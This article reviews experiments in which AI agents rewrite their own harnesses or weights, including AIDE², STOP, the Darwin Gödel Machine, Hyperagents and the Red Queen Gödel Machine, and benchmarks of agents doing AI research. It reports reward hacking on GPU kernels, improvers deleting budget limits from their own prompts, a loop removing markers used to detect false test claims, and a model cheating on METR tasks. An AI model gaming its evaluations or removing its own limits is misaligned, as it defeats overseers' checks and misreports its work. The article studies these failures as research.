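The researchers compared the starting agent, the incumbents from steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent on benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The ALE-Bench score is average performance in programming contests, the MLE-Bench score is average percentile in Kaggle competitions, and the FML-Bench score is average improvement over the starting code. The task based on WeatherBench 2 is to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model, and the score is the gain in forecast skill over the unmodified core. Higher is better in every column, and ± figures are standard errors.

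| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (start) | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The improvement over AIDE₀ is convincing. Both later versions did better on all four benchmarks, and the gains on the first three are several times the noise. The loop improved the agent, and the gain carried over to tasks the loop had never used.

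The comparison with the human-built agent is much less clear. AIDE₈₅'s biggest clear win is on ALE-Bench, where it leads by 279 points. But the human-built agent scored no higher there than AIDE₀, so two years of engineering hadn't helped with this kind of problem. ALE-Bench also resembles one of the three types of task used for selection, which is where you would expect a tuned agent to do best.

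Srikanth and colleagues defend their baseline, a human-built agent, with results from FML-Bench, where it scored above six agents that the benchmark's creators had tested, including Karpathy's autoresearch. They concede that the margins among the leaders are small relative to the noise. They also left out the agent that the benchmark's creators introduced with it, because they wanted to compare their baseline with agents developed independently of the benchmark. The baseline does look strong on FML-Bench, but AIDE₈₅ only ties with it there, at 19.9 against 19.6, and AIDE₈₅'s largest lead comes where the baseline is weak.

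The tie on FML-Bench may understate how good AIDE₈₅ is. Its prompts are several times shorter than the human-built agent's, so it probably reached the same score for less money. Each agent got 100 steps regardless of cost, so AIDE₈₅ couldn't use the savings to make more attempts.

On MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅'s lead of 0.014 is about one standard error of the difference, which is too small to rely on. AIDE₄₇'s lead of 0.022 is more reliable, but AIDE₄₇ wasn't the loop's final choice, and picking it after seeing the results would reintroduce selection bias.

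The weather result is the most interesting because none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ each found the same family of changes to the model's numerics in all three runs, while AIDE₀ and the human-built agent each found something comparable in at most one. The rewritten agents seem more reliable at finding this improvement. But it is the only evidence that the gains extend to an unfamiliar domain, and it comes from a single task with three runs per agent.

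In the second half of the run, the ALE-Bench score rose by 77 points between AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅, while the other three scores barely moved. The researchers say some unevenness between strong versions is expected when the loop selects on an average over very different tasks. That is reasonable, but the rising grade in the last 50 steps still didn't reflect broad improvement.

### Do the gains carry over to stronger models?

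A harness tuned around a cheap model might only compensate for that model's weaknesses. To check, the researchers ran AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with Gemini 3 Flash and with two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at \$20 per run.

On ALE-Bench, the new harness helped all three models. Flash with AIDE₈₅ scored 1858, slightly above Fable 5's 1796 with AIDE₀. This doesn't show that a good harness can replace a better model in general. Both had the same \$20 budget, which buys many more attempts with a cheap model, and AIDE₈₅ is designed to use extra attempts. AIDE₀ was also handicapped because 48 of its 300 runs in this comparison stopped early when the prompt exceeded the context window. Avoiding that failure is a real improvement, but an engineer could have fixed it in a few hours.

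On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5, the strongest model on that benchmark, AIDE₈₅ scored within one standard error of AIDE₀. That result is too weak to support Srikanth and colleagues' claim that the gains transfer across all three models on both benchmarks. A strong model may need less help from its harness, or these competitions may leave it little room to improve. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't include the human-built agent, so it can't show whether AIDE₈₅ keeps its lead over that agent as models improve.

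*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller test. An outer loop running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent four rounds improving a harness on three systems optimisation tasks. The gains carried over to other systems optimisation tasks and to a new model, but not clearly to unrelated tasks. The study suggests that the loop would need a more varied set of starting tasks to produce broader gains. AIDE² had a more varied set, which may be why its gains carried over more widely.

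### Less reward hacking

Selecting agents by score could favor agents that game the score. The researchers tested this on GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out a single operation on a graphics chip. The selection tasks did not include writing kernels. Each agent had 20 steps to speed up kernels from KernelBench and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train GPT-2, an image transformer and a convolutional network, and measured the speed-up there.

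This gave 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original on its own, but either crashed in the training program or lost more than half its speed-up there. By this measure, AIDE₀ hacked 55 per cent of pairs, AIDE₄₇ 39 per cent and AIDE₈₅ 32 per cent. The human-built agent hacked 39 per cent.

Those percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 of the 38 pairs. The fall from 21 to 12 is suggestive. It is about two standard errors if the pairs are independent, but they may not be if the same kernel appears in more than one training program. AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent differ by three pairs, which could easily be chance.

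The definition also counts an honest kernel as a hack if it happens to suit the isolated test better than it suits the training program. An agent that never sped anything up would have a hack rate of zero, so a low rate means more if the agent's kernels are also fast in real use. The rate probably also depends on how long the agent searches. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the earlier study of GPU code, it more than doubled over a longer search, so the rates measured over 20 steps may understate the problem for all four agents.

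Noqta attributes the fall in the rate to the hidden grade, which makes gaming the public score a losing strategy. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese review of self-improving systems, likewise says that hidden tests reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has run the same loop without a hidden grade. The new line in the coding prompts, which tells the model to prefer robust solutions, might explain much of the fall. If so, the loop found a useful instruction that a person could add to any agent by hand. Srikanth and colleagues also suggest that the added safeguards may account for the fall, but their test doesn't identify which rewrites caused it.

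### The July figures

The July announcement gave different numbers. Noqta reported a fall from 63 to 34 per cent, with the human-built agent at 42, and the newsletter The Innermost Loop also gave 63 and 34 in *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026). The September paper doesn't explain the change.

The July figures of 63, 42 and 34 per cent correspond to 24, 16 and 13 out of 38 pairs, so they fit the same number of pairs as the September figures. The researchers may have kept the pairs and changed the threshold for a hack, or measured the speed-ups again. Either would move a few borderline cases, here three for AIDE₀ and one each for AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent. This is a guess. The conclusion is much the same with either set of figures, but the starting rate differs by eight points between them, which is a good reason not to quote any of them as precise.

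The July account also listed only three outside benchmarks. The September paper is fairer because it includes FML-Bench, on which AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent perform equally well.

### The ignition test

*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes the four levels Weco uses to rank self-improving systems. At level 0, the loop can run, but people still improve the agent faster. At level 1, the loop is a better investment than human engineering. At level 2, called ignition, the improved agent is also better at making improvements. At level 3, progress keeps accelerating on a constant budget. Weco claims to have reached only level 1.

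To test for level 2, the researchers compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent in the outer loop. Both worked on improving AIDE₄₇, so this was the only part of the experiment in which an agent rewrote its own code. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇'s average reached its final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but individual runs varied too much for the researchers to claim a difference in speed or result. They call the test inconclusive, concluding only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse in the role, and say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

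*Self-Improving AI* (2026), a commentary on the field, goes further, saying that the ignition test failed because the improved agent had not become a better improver. With only three runs per side, the data don't show that either.

The final grade may also be a poor measure for comparing improvers. The main run ended at 0.778 and both sides of the ignition test averaged about 0.78, which suggests that the grade levels off there, perhaps because these tasks leave little more to gain with Gemini 3 Flash. If so, a better improver would reach the same ceiling sooner, and the final grades would look alike even if the improvers were very different. It would then make more sense to compare speed, where AIDE₄₇ seemed to be ahead. A harder set of tasks might make it possible to distinguish the two with fewer runs than this set would need.

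### Eight days against two years

Noqta put the pace of AIDE² at roughly 100 times that of manual work, which is about two years divided by eight days. This comparison is misleading. The human-built agent wrote every rewrite in the main run, so the eight-day run depended on the two years of engineering. The loop also started from a human-designed version of AIDE and ran on human-chosen tasks. A better comparison would give a team of engineers the same starting agent, tasks and compute budget, and see how far they got.

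The engineers also had constraints that the loop, which only had to raise a grade, did not. A production agent has to support existing features, run on the company's infrastructure and be maintainable. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the agents the loop produced are complex and hard to interpret, and that this could make them harder to deploy. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of automated harness improvement in general, found a similar gap between benchmark gains and practical usefulness, and warns that relying on benchmark scores alone can favour agents that are brittle or expensive to run. AIDE²'s fixed budgets do more to limit expense than to prevent brittleness.

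Everyone who wrote the paper works for Weco, whose product uses the AIDE algorithm to optimise customers' code, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The result is still worth considering, and they reported several things that a sales pitch would have left out, such as the tie on FML-Bench and the safeguard that never did anything. But the company designed the loop, chose the tasks and built the baseline, so independent replication would be very valuable. In late November 2026, 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 described the result as a first-party report without adequate independent replication.

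Weco's repeat runs leave it unclear whether a typical run produces an agent that does well on other tasks, or whether the main run was better than usual. Two agents from the main run were tested on outside benchmarks, but the evidence from the other two runs consists of grades on the selection tasks. This weakness is common. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 60 per cent tested the result on tasks not used in selection, but only 22 per cent did so for two or more repeats of the whole loop. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only 4 compared the old and new improvers from the same starting point on the same budget. Weco made that comparison for AIDE², found no clear difference, and so did not claim a better improver.

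Other work suggests that gains from this kind of loop could shrink on new tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a critique by Wang and colleagues in which automated harness improvement gained only 0.6 percentage points when the search and the evaluation used separate tasks. AIDE² improved far more than that on its starting agent, but that agent had been stripped down and had an obvious flaw in its memory. A replication starting from a strong agent would show how much a loop can add after the easy repairs have been made.

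## Other experiments with self-modifying agents

Language models were rewriting their own harnesses well before AIDE², and in 2026 several teams went further than Weco. One let the agent rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes, another retrained the underlying model, and a third let the evaluator change too. AIDE² left open whether a loop can produce a better improver and how much it can add to an agent that is already good, and these teams' results bear on both questions.

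### Early systems

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) starts with an improver, a short program that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself. Round $t$ is

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L),$$

where $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds and $L$ is the language model, which never changes. The function $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by having it work on a set of tasks and averaging the scores of its solutions.

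Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, developed the improver on one puzzle. The task is to work out from partly mislabelled examples whether a hidden set of bits adds up to an odd number. The average score on fresh instances rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

The researchers then gave a good improver from the fourth round five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. The gain was only 1.5 points on an assignment problem, but the score on random logic puzzles rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent. This is evidence that the new program is better at improving other programs. It may still be no better at improving improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that a program can get better at one without getting better at the other. When they wrote the budget limits into the improver's own prompt,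 later rounds deleted them, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the loop doesn't edit.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a whole coding agent. Each agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. An archive keeps every version that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, so lower-scoring agents can still become parents. In one run, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents and that a greedy loop would have discarded.

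After 80 new agents, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been easier, and about a third of the apparent gain on them was probably selection bias.

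The other improvements carried over well. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one that evolved there, though the agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 for the starting agent. Some of the rewrites made the agent attempt each task several times and pick the best answer, so part of the improvement may have come from extra compute.

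The researchers also tried the loop on a safety problem, agents that claim to have run tests when they haven't. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the loop produced real countermeasures, such as flagging false claims, but in some cases it removed the markers used to detect those claims. Removing the markers defeated the check without making the agent more truthful, and was possible only because the agent could edit part of its own evaluation.

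### Choosing ancestors by their descendants

Because an agent's own score is a poor guide to its descendants, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, chooses which agent to modify next by clade metaproductivity. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, and its metaproductivity is the share of benchmark attempts that succeed across the whole group:

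$$\text{CMP}(a) = \frac{S_a^C}{S_a^C + F_a^C},$$

where $S_a^C$ and $F_a^C$ are the successes and failures in the clade of agent $a$. Suppose agent A passes 40 per cent of tasks and its clade passes 35, while agent B passes 30 and its clade passes 45. A search that ranks agents by their own scores would favour A, but this one would favour B. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* explains, the search draws a plausible success rate at random for each clade, given its results so far, and expands the agent with the highest draw. Clades with few results therefore still get a chance.

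The Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. One of its agents, evolved with GPT-5 mini but run on GPT-5, matched the best verified human-built agents on a related benchmark. Under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true metaproductivity of every clade could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but a real search has only estimates. Descendants also inherit their ancestor's code, so a clade may be productive because its ancestor was a good starting point rather than because that ancestor was good at making improvements.

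### Rewriting the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine written by people analyses each agent's results and generates instructions for what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that routine editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself.

Editing your own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at self-modification. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers has no such advantage. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. It reached 0.590 after the researchers customised its routine by hand, and the hyperagent version reached 0.710 without any customisation. In a robotics task, the hand-customised version scored 0.348 and the hyperagent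 0.372. Neither of the hyperagent's leads over the hand-customised version was statistically significant, so the results suggest that the hyperagent can replace hand-tuning but don't show that it does better.

To test whether the meta agent had improved, the researchers moved hyperagents from these runs to the new domain of grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. They stopped each meta agent from changing itself, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how much better the best one was than the agent it started from. The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the hyperagents from earlier runs. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, since moving it alone gave 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100.

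This is the clearest evidence of a better improver in any of these experiments. The methods it had learned were fairly ordinary. The hyperagents had built a score tracker and a file of notes. In one note, they recorded that an earlier version was accurate but too harsh and that another was better balanced, and they proposed combining the two.

The size of the gap is misleading, though. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because the model couldn't grade, and the original meta agent mostly failed to fix this in 50 tries. An improver that had learned only to check the output format would still win by a wide margin. When the researchers let the meta agent keep changing and ran the loop for 200 iterations, starting from scratch gave 0.610 and starting from a transferred hyperagent gave 0.640, not a significant difference. So the earlier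 experience helped at first but made no clear difference by the end. Starting from a good human-built grader, the loop raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

### Retraining the weights

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, also changed the model's weights. Their model, Qwen3.6-27B, carries out research tasks, judges the results and writes the workflow. The workflow is a prompt that divides a task among several copies of the model and specifies what each copy must report back. Each cycle has two stages:

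1. For each task, the model tries a workflow and compares the output with the best so far. It keeps whichever it prefers and writes a new workflow based on its own feedback.
2. The model runs the best workflow 18 times and ranks the outputs in a tournament. The researchers then fine-tune it on records of the top 15 runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt.

The second stage teaches the model to divide up work without being told to. The original model delegated work to another copy in 1 of 110 runs. After two cycles, the model did so in 87 of 110.

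The researchers used outside judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, only to measure the results. On three research tasks kept out of training, the judges preferred the retrained model's work to the original's in 53.9 per cent of decided comparisons after one cycle and 69.9 per cent after two. Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. The score on MLR-Bench, which covers open-ended machine learning research, rose from 1.58 to 2.40. The change on DSBench, a data science benchmark, was well within the noise, and the score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, did not improve. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the score per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four research benchmarks. On DSBench, the score itself rose by only about 2 per cent, so nearly all of the gain per token came from shorter output.

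They also tested whether retraining made the model better at writing workflows. The original model carried out workflows written by itself and by the once-retrained model, and the outside judges preferred the results from the retrained model's workflows 64 per cent of the time. Because the same model carried out both sets, the difference came from the workflows. But most of the 12 tasks in this comparison had supplied training data, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The model also became a better judge, agreeing with the outside judges 93 per cent of the time after two cycles, up from 73 per cent. The researchers had trained it only to do tasks, so both improvements were side effects.

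### Hidden tasks and stronger starting points

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) measured how much a loop's gains depend on how good the starting agent is in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. An ordinary coding agent, the optimiser, improves the harness of a different agent that runs on a fixed model, so neither agent modifies itself. This allows a controlled comparison of many runs on the same problem. The main experiment tested five models, each with three coding harnesses, on four tasks and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 180 runs.

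The optimiser sees full records of development cases but only an average score on validation cases. The final harness then runs on test cases that the optimiser never sees. The researchers report the gain as a share of the room for improvement,

$$g = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{starting score}}{1 - \text{starting score}},$$

so a gain of 0.5 closes half the distance to a perfect score.

The gains held up on the hidden tasks. Claude Opus 5, the best optimiser, averaged between 0.60 and 0.67 on questions about office documents and between 0.19 and 0.28 on Terminal-Bench, depending on which coding harness it used itself. But in 115 of the 162 runs with a validation measurement, the final harness scored lower on the test than the best validation score. Selection bias probably explains some of that drop. On three of the four tasks, every harness also lost part of its gain when the researchers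 moved it to a different model.

The starting harness mattered a great deal. Further runs brought the total to 270 on two benchmarks, each with three starting harnesses.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant questions) | Non-working stub | 0.000 | 0.310 |
| | OpenCode, an existing coding agent | 0.475 | 0.163 |
| | Working research agent | 0.596 | 0.023 |
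| Terminal-Bench | Non-working stub | 0.000 | 0.309 |
| | Simple command loop | 0.241 | 0.132 |
| | OpenCode | 0.380 | 0.019 |

With OpenCode on Terminal-Bench, optimisers gained about one point out of a possible 62. The model may have been the limit by then, since no harness can make it solve every task. Even so, these results are a reason to expect less from AIDE²'s method on an agent that engineers have already tuned.

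Optimisers can still compete with human-built harnesses. When the gains are converted back into scores, the best optimiser on each task averaged about 0.78 on the office documents, compared with 0.73 for the best of five existing harnesses, and about 0.76 on a web research benchmark, compared with 0.70. The optimisers reached only about 0.45 on Terminal-Bench and GAIA, where the best existing harnesses scored 0.61 and 0.51 respectively.

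Hidden cases can't expose a harness that exploits a quirk of the whole benchmark. *Bad Genius* (2026) proposes having a second agent, the challenger, look for a valid variant of the benchmark on which the latest gain disappears. If it finds one, later changes to the harness must also hold up on that variant.

### Better improvers, and how long the gains last

STOP, hyperagents and multi-agent self-supervision each compared an old improver with a new one, and the new one did better each time. The ignition test for AIDE² had no clear winner, perhaps partly because AIDE₄₇ was compared with a stronger improver, Weco's production agent. STOP's first improver was only a few lines long, the first hyperagent could barely improve anything outside coding, and Qwen had no training in writing workflows. It seems fairly easy for a loop to turn a poor improver into a decent one, but none of these experiments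 shows a loop improving on a good one.

There is also little evidence that the gains keep growing. The second cycle of multi-agent self-supervision looks stronger than the first, since the judges preferred the first model to the original 53.9 per cent of the time and the second model to the first 60.8 per cent of the time. But this compares only two cycles on three tasks. Lee and colleagues leave speeding up the gains in each cycle to future work.

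Most of the searches were too short to show where progress stops. STOP ran for about four rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still finding better agents near the end of its 80 iterations, and Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a longer run would continue to help. In a version where the starting agent wrote all the changes, the gains levelled off early, which suggests the gains lasted longer in the full system because improved agents wrote the changes. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so repeating it many times would be expensive.

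### Letting the evaluator change

A search can also stall when the best agents pass nearly every test task they are capable of passing, because the score then stops distinguishing good agents from better ones. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), a team led from Cambridge, tried to avoid this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* by improving the evaluator along with the agent. The name comes from the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

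The search runs in epochs. During an epoch, one learned evaluator, such as an AI code reviewer, stays frozen and grades every agent while the search develops challengers to it. At the end of the epoch, the search compares the evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. If a challenger does best, it becomes the new evaluator, and the search deletes every score that depended on the old one. Otherwise, agents would keep credit for high scores from an evaluator that the search no longer uses.

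The search ranks both agents and evaluators by a pessimistic estimate of their success rate, to avoid rewarding luck. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the estimate is a low percentile of the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S,\, 1+F)$. At the fifth percentile, 80 successes in 100 trials give about 0.73, while 9 successes in 10 trials give about 0.64. If the scores on the anchor are accurate to within $\eta$, choosing the evaluator with the highest score can't lower the true quality by more than $2\eta$.

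The main test was on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, and the baseline combined a hyperagent with the Huxley-Gödel method of choosing ancestors. The baseline search stopped finding better coding agents, while the Red Queen search continued to improve. On held-out tasks, the final agents scored 82.1 and 75.0 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for the same model in a simple harness.

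The gain over the simple harness is large, but the seven-point lead over the baseline is less certain. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/112, which suggests each is based on 112 graded attempts. If so, the lead is eight attempts, or about 1.3 standard errors. On Polyglot the lead was under two points, 71.7 against 69.9, though the Red Queen search used fewer tokens.

In a robotics experiment, researchers put a growing obstacle in the path of a walking robot, then tested whether the resulting agents could also teach it to jump. All five searches with the obstacle succeeded, compared with three of five without it. Making the task harder is a milder change than replacing the evaluator, because the same simulator still determines success.

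### The dispute over moving evaluators

The case for changing the evaluator is strongest where no good test exists. No automatic test exists for a good scientific paper, for example, but records show which papers human reviewers accepted, so a loop can train a reviewer model on those records and use it to train a writer model. But the writer and reviewer can then change together, so a rising score may mean that the papers are better, that the reviewer has become more lenient, or that the writer has learned what this reviewer scores highly.

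In Iacob and colleagues' experiments on writing proofs, a panel of three AI graders gave the best prover an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-built system. One of the graders came from the same search as the prover. Without that grader, the prover no longer led, averaging 4.03 to the human-built system's 4.08.

The result for papers is more robust. Four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the best writer's papers on average, compared with 21.8 per cent of the baseline writer's, and each reviewer accepted more of the best writer's papers. The search that found the best writer cost about five times as much as the baseline's, but a writer found at a similar cost to the baseline reached 38.8 per cent. The absolute acceptance rates mean very little, however, because one reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86 per cent. The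 AI reviewers may also miss the same flaws, and no human reviewer saw any of the papers.

The methods differ in what they hold fixed.

| System | What changes | What judges it during the search | What anchors the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | A scoring function | The function never changes |
| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | A coding agent | Benchmark tests | The tests never change |
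| Hyperagents | The task agent and its improver | Tests, human labels or a simulator | None of these change, nor does the rule for choosing parents |
| HarnessOpt-Bench | Another agent's harness | Development and validation scores | Hidden test cases |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agent, its improver and the evaluator | A learned evaluator, plus tests where they exist | New evaluators must win on fixed examples |
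| Multi-agent self-supervision | The workflow and the model's weights | The same model | Nothing during the search; stronger models judge the result |

Multi-agent self-supervision is the riskiest approach because the model that produces the work also decides which work to learn from. The model's growing agreement with the outside judges suggests that it did not drift over two cycles. But those judges are also language models, and nothing inside the loop would correct a shared bias during a longer run.

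The Red Queen method has an anchor only for the evaluator and the coding agent. For papers and proofs, a higher score on the anchor shows that the evaluator is better at judging the fixed examples, which may not resemble what the agent later produces. The reviewer from the baseline search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions about 80 per cent of the time. But the method treats every accepted AI paper as a mistake. If the writer improves, some of those papers will deserve acceptance, and the evaluator will learn to reject good work.

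## Benchmarks of AI agents doing AI research

In all of these experiments, people gave the loop a problem they had already turned into code with a score. How far such loops can go towards improving AI itself depends on how much of AI research agents can do, which several benchmarks try to measure. Doing well on them is necessary for self-improvement but doesn't prove it. An agent could be excellent at training small models and still contribute nothing to its own successor if its tricks stop working at a larger scale or the people building the successor already use them.

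*RE-Bench* (2024) was an early benchmark of this kind from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a GPU program. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

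Agents can now handle much longer tasks. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 71 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The 95 per cent interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is wide because METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider the estimate robust, but even 13 hours is past the point where the agents of 2024 fell behind. METR also concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

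### Training small language models

Benchmarks disagree most sharply about one of the narrowest jobs in AI research, which is training a small language model within fixed limits.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes at the start to 96.8 seconds by early 2026. One of the improvements was Muon, an optimiser later used to train the large model Kimi K2. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that then cut another 1.6 seconds in eight iterations, mainly by making the GPU code use memory better. It was the third AI system to contribute to the record, and none of the three contributions sped up training by more than 2 per cent. The agents in *NanoGPT-Bench* (2026) also made small gains, recovering 9.3 per cent of human progress and using most of their compute to tune settings.

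The *Vals RSI Index*, from the AI model evaluation company Vals AI, includes a similar task on which agents did much better. The agent gets a basic training program, one H100 and 24 hours to lower the trained model's bits per byte (the measure autoresearch also uses) on Wikipedia text. Vals AI then runs the submitted program three times from scratch, for 30 minutes each, and scores the resulting models on text the agent never saw. The starting program scores 1.370, and the human reference scores 0.850. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.823, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also beat the human reference.

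These results are compatible because the human baselines are so different. The reference of 0.850 comes from a single 2019 paper. The best submissions combined components such as rotary position embeddings and SwiGLU layers, which are standard now but mostly appeared after that paper. Applying several years of published progress in a day is impressive, but the agents didn't have to discover it. The speedrun record already uses most of the tricks its contestants know, so an agent has to find something they missed to beat it.

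### Tuning settings or changing the algorithm

If agents mostly tune settings, their gains may run out quickly. A better training algorithm would be more valuable because every later training run could use it, including the run that produces the next agent. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) tests whether agents look for better training algorithms.

The benchmark has ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm. The agent has four hours on one B300 GPU to improve the algorithm, and it can check a proxy measure that takes little compute any number of times. The result depends only on the agent's code, which the researchers run from scratch for up to 12 hours. An evaluator that the agent can't reach then scores the resulting model. For comparison, the researchers also run the repository's original code under the same limits.

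To combine ten different measures, Chi and colleagues use a scale on which 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. Above 0.1 the score is

$$\sigma = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{x - x_b}{x^* - x_b},$$

where $x$ is the submission's result, $x_b$ is the original algorithm's and $x^*$ is the best possible, with a logarithm applied first to one of the measures. Six models, run at various levels of reasoning effort, gave 29 configurations. The mean score in August 2026 was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 was the best model, with an average of 0.250, and 124 of the 290 attempts scored below the code they started from.

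The scale makes agents look worse than they are, because a perfect score is impossible on some tasks. In one, agents fine-tune a coding model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A score of 1 would require the model to solve every test problem, but with the original recipe it solves 12.7 per cent. Agents also did badly compared with the original recipe, which is a more reasonable standard. Only one configuration clearly beat it, reaching 13.8 per cent.

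The agents' changes are more informative than their scores. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the edits in each submission. Of the 263 submissions with changes it could classify, 141 changed only run settings, such as the length, the learning rate or which checkpoint to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its loss, update rule, data or training signal. Their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models were more likely to make such changes, so the gap doesn't show how much the changes themselves helped.

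The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 64 per cent at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents' tendency to tune the model's settings instead is therefore not a fixed limit of language models, and a benchmark that runs them at low effort will exaggerate it.

A submission can change how a model learns without inventing a better algorithm. One repository uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve puzzles, and the model trained with its original code solves 17 per cent of them. The submissions with perfect scores generated puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves. This is sensible engineering, but it only works when a program can already compute the answer. Excluding this task narrows the gap between the two groups of submissions, leaving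 them at 0.182 and 0.128.

Another repository prunes a trained model, deleting some of its weights in a single pass. One submission added 666 training steps and cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 53.4 to about 13. The original code does no training, so at least part of that gain probably came from extra compute.

### Which search strategy works best

*FML-bench* holds the model fixed and varies the agent's search strategy. Its 18 tasks cover ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and continual learning, and each starts from an established method in a public codebase. All six agents ran on GPT-5.4 with the same code editor, and each got 100 experiments per task and three repeats. Using the same editor matters because agents normally come with their own editors and tools, so a better editor can be mistaken for a better research strategy.

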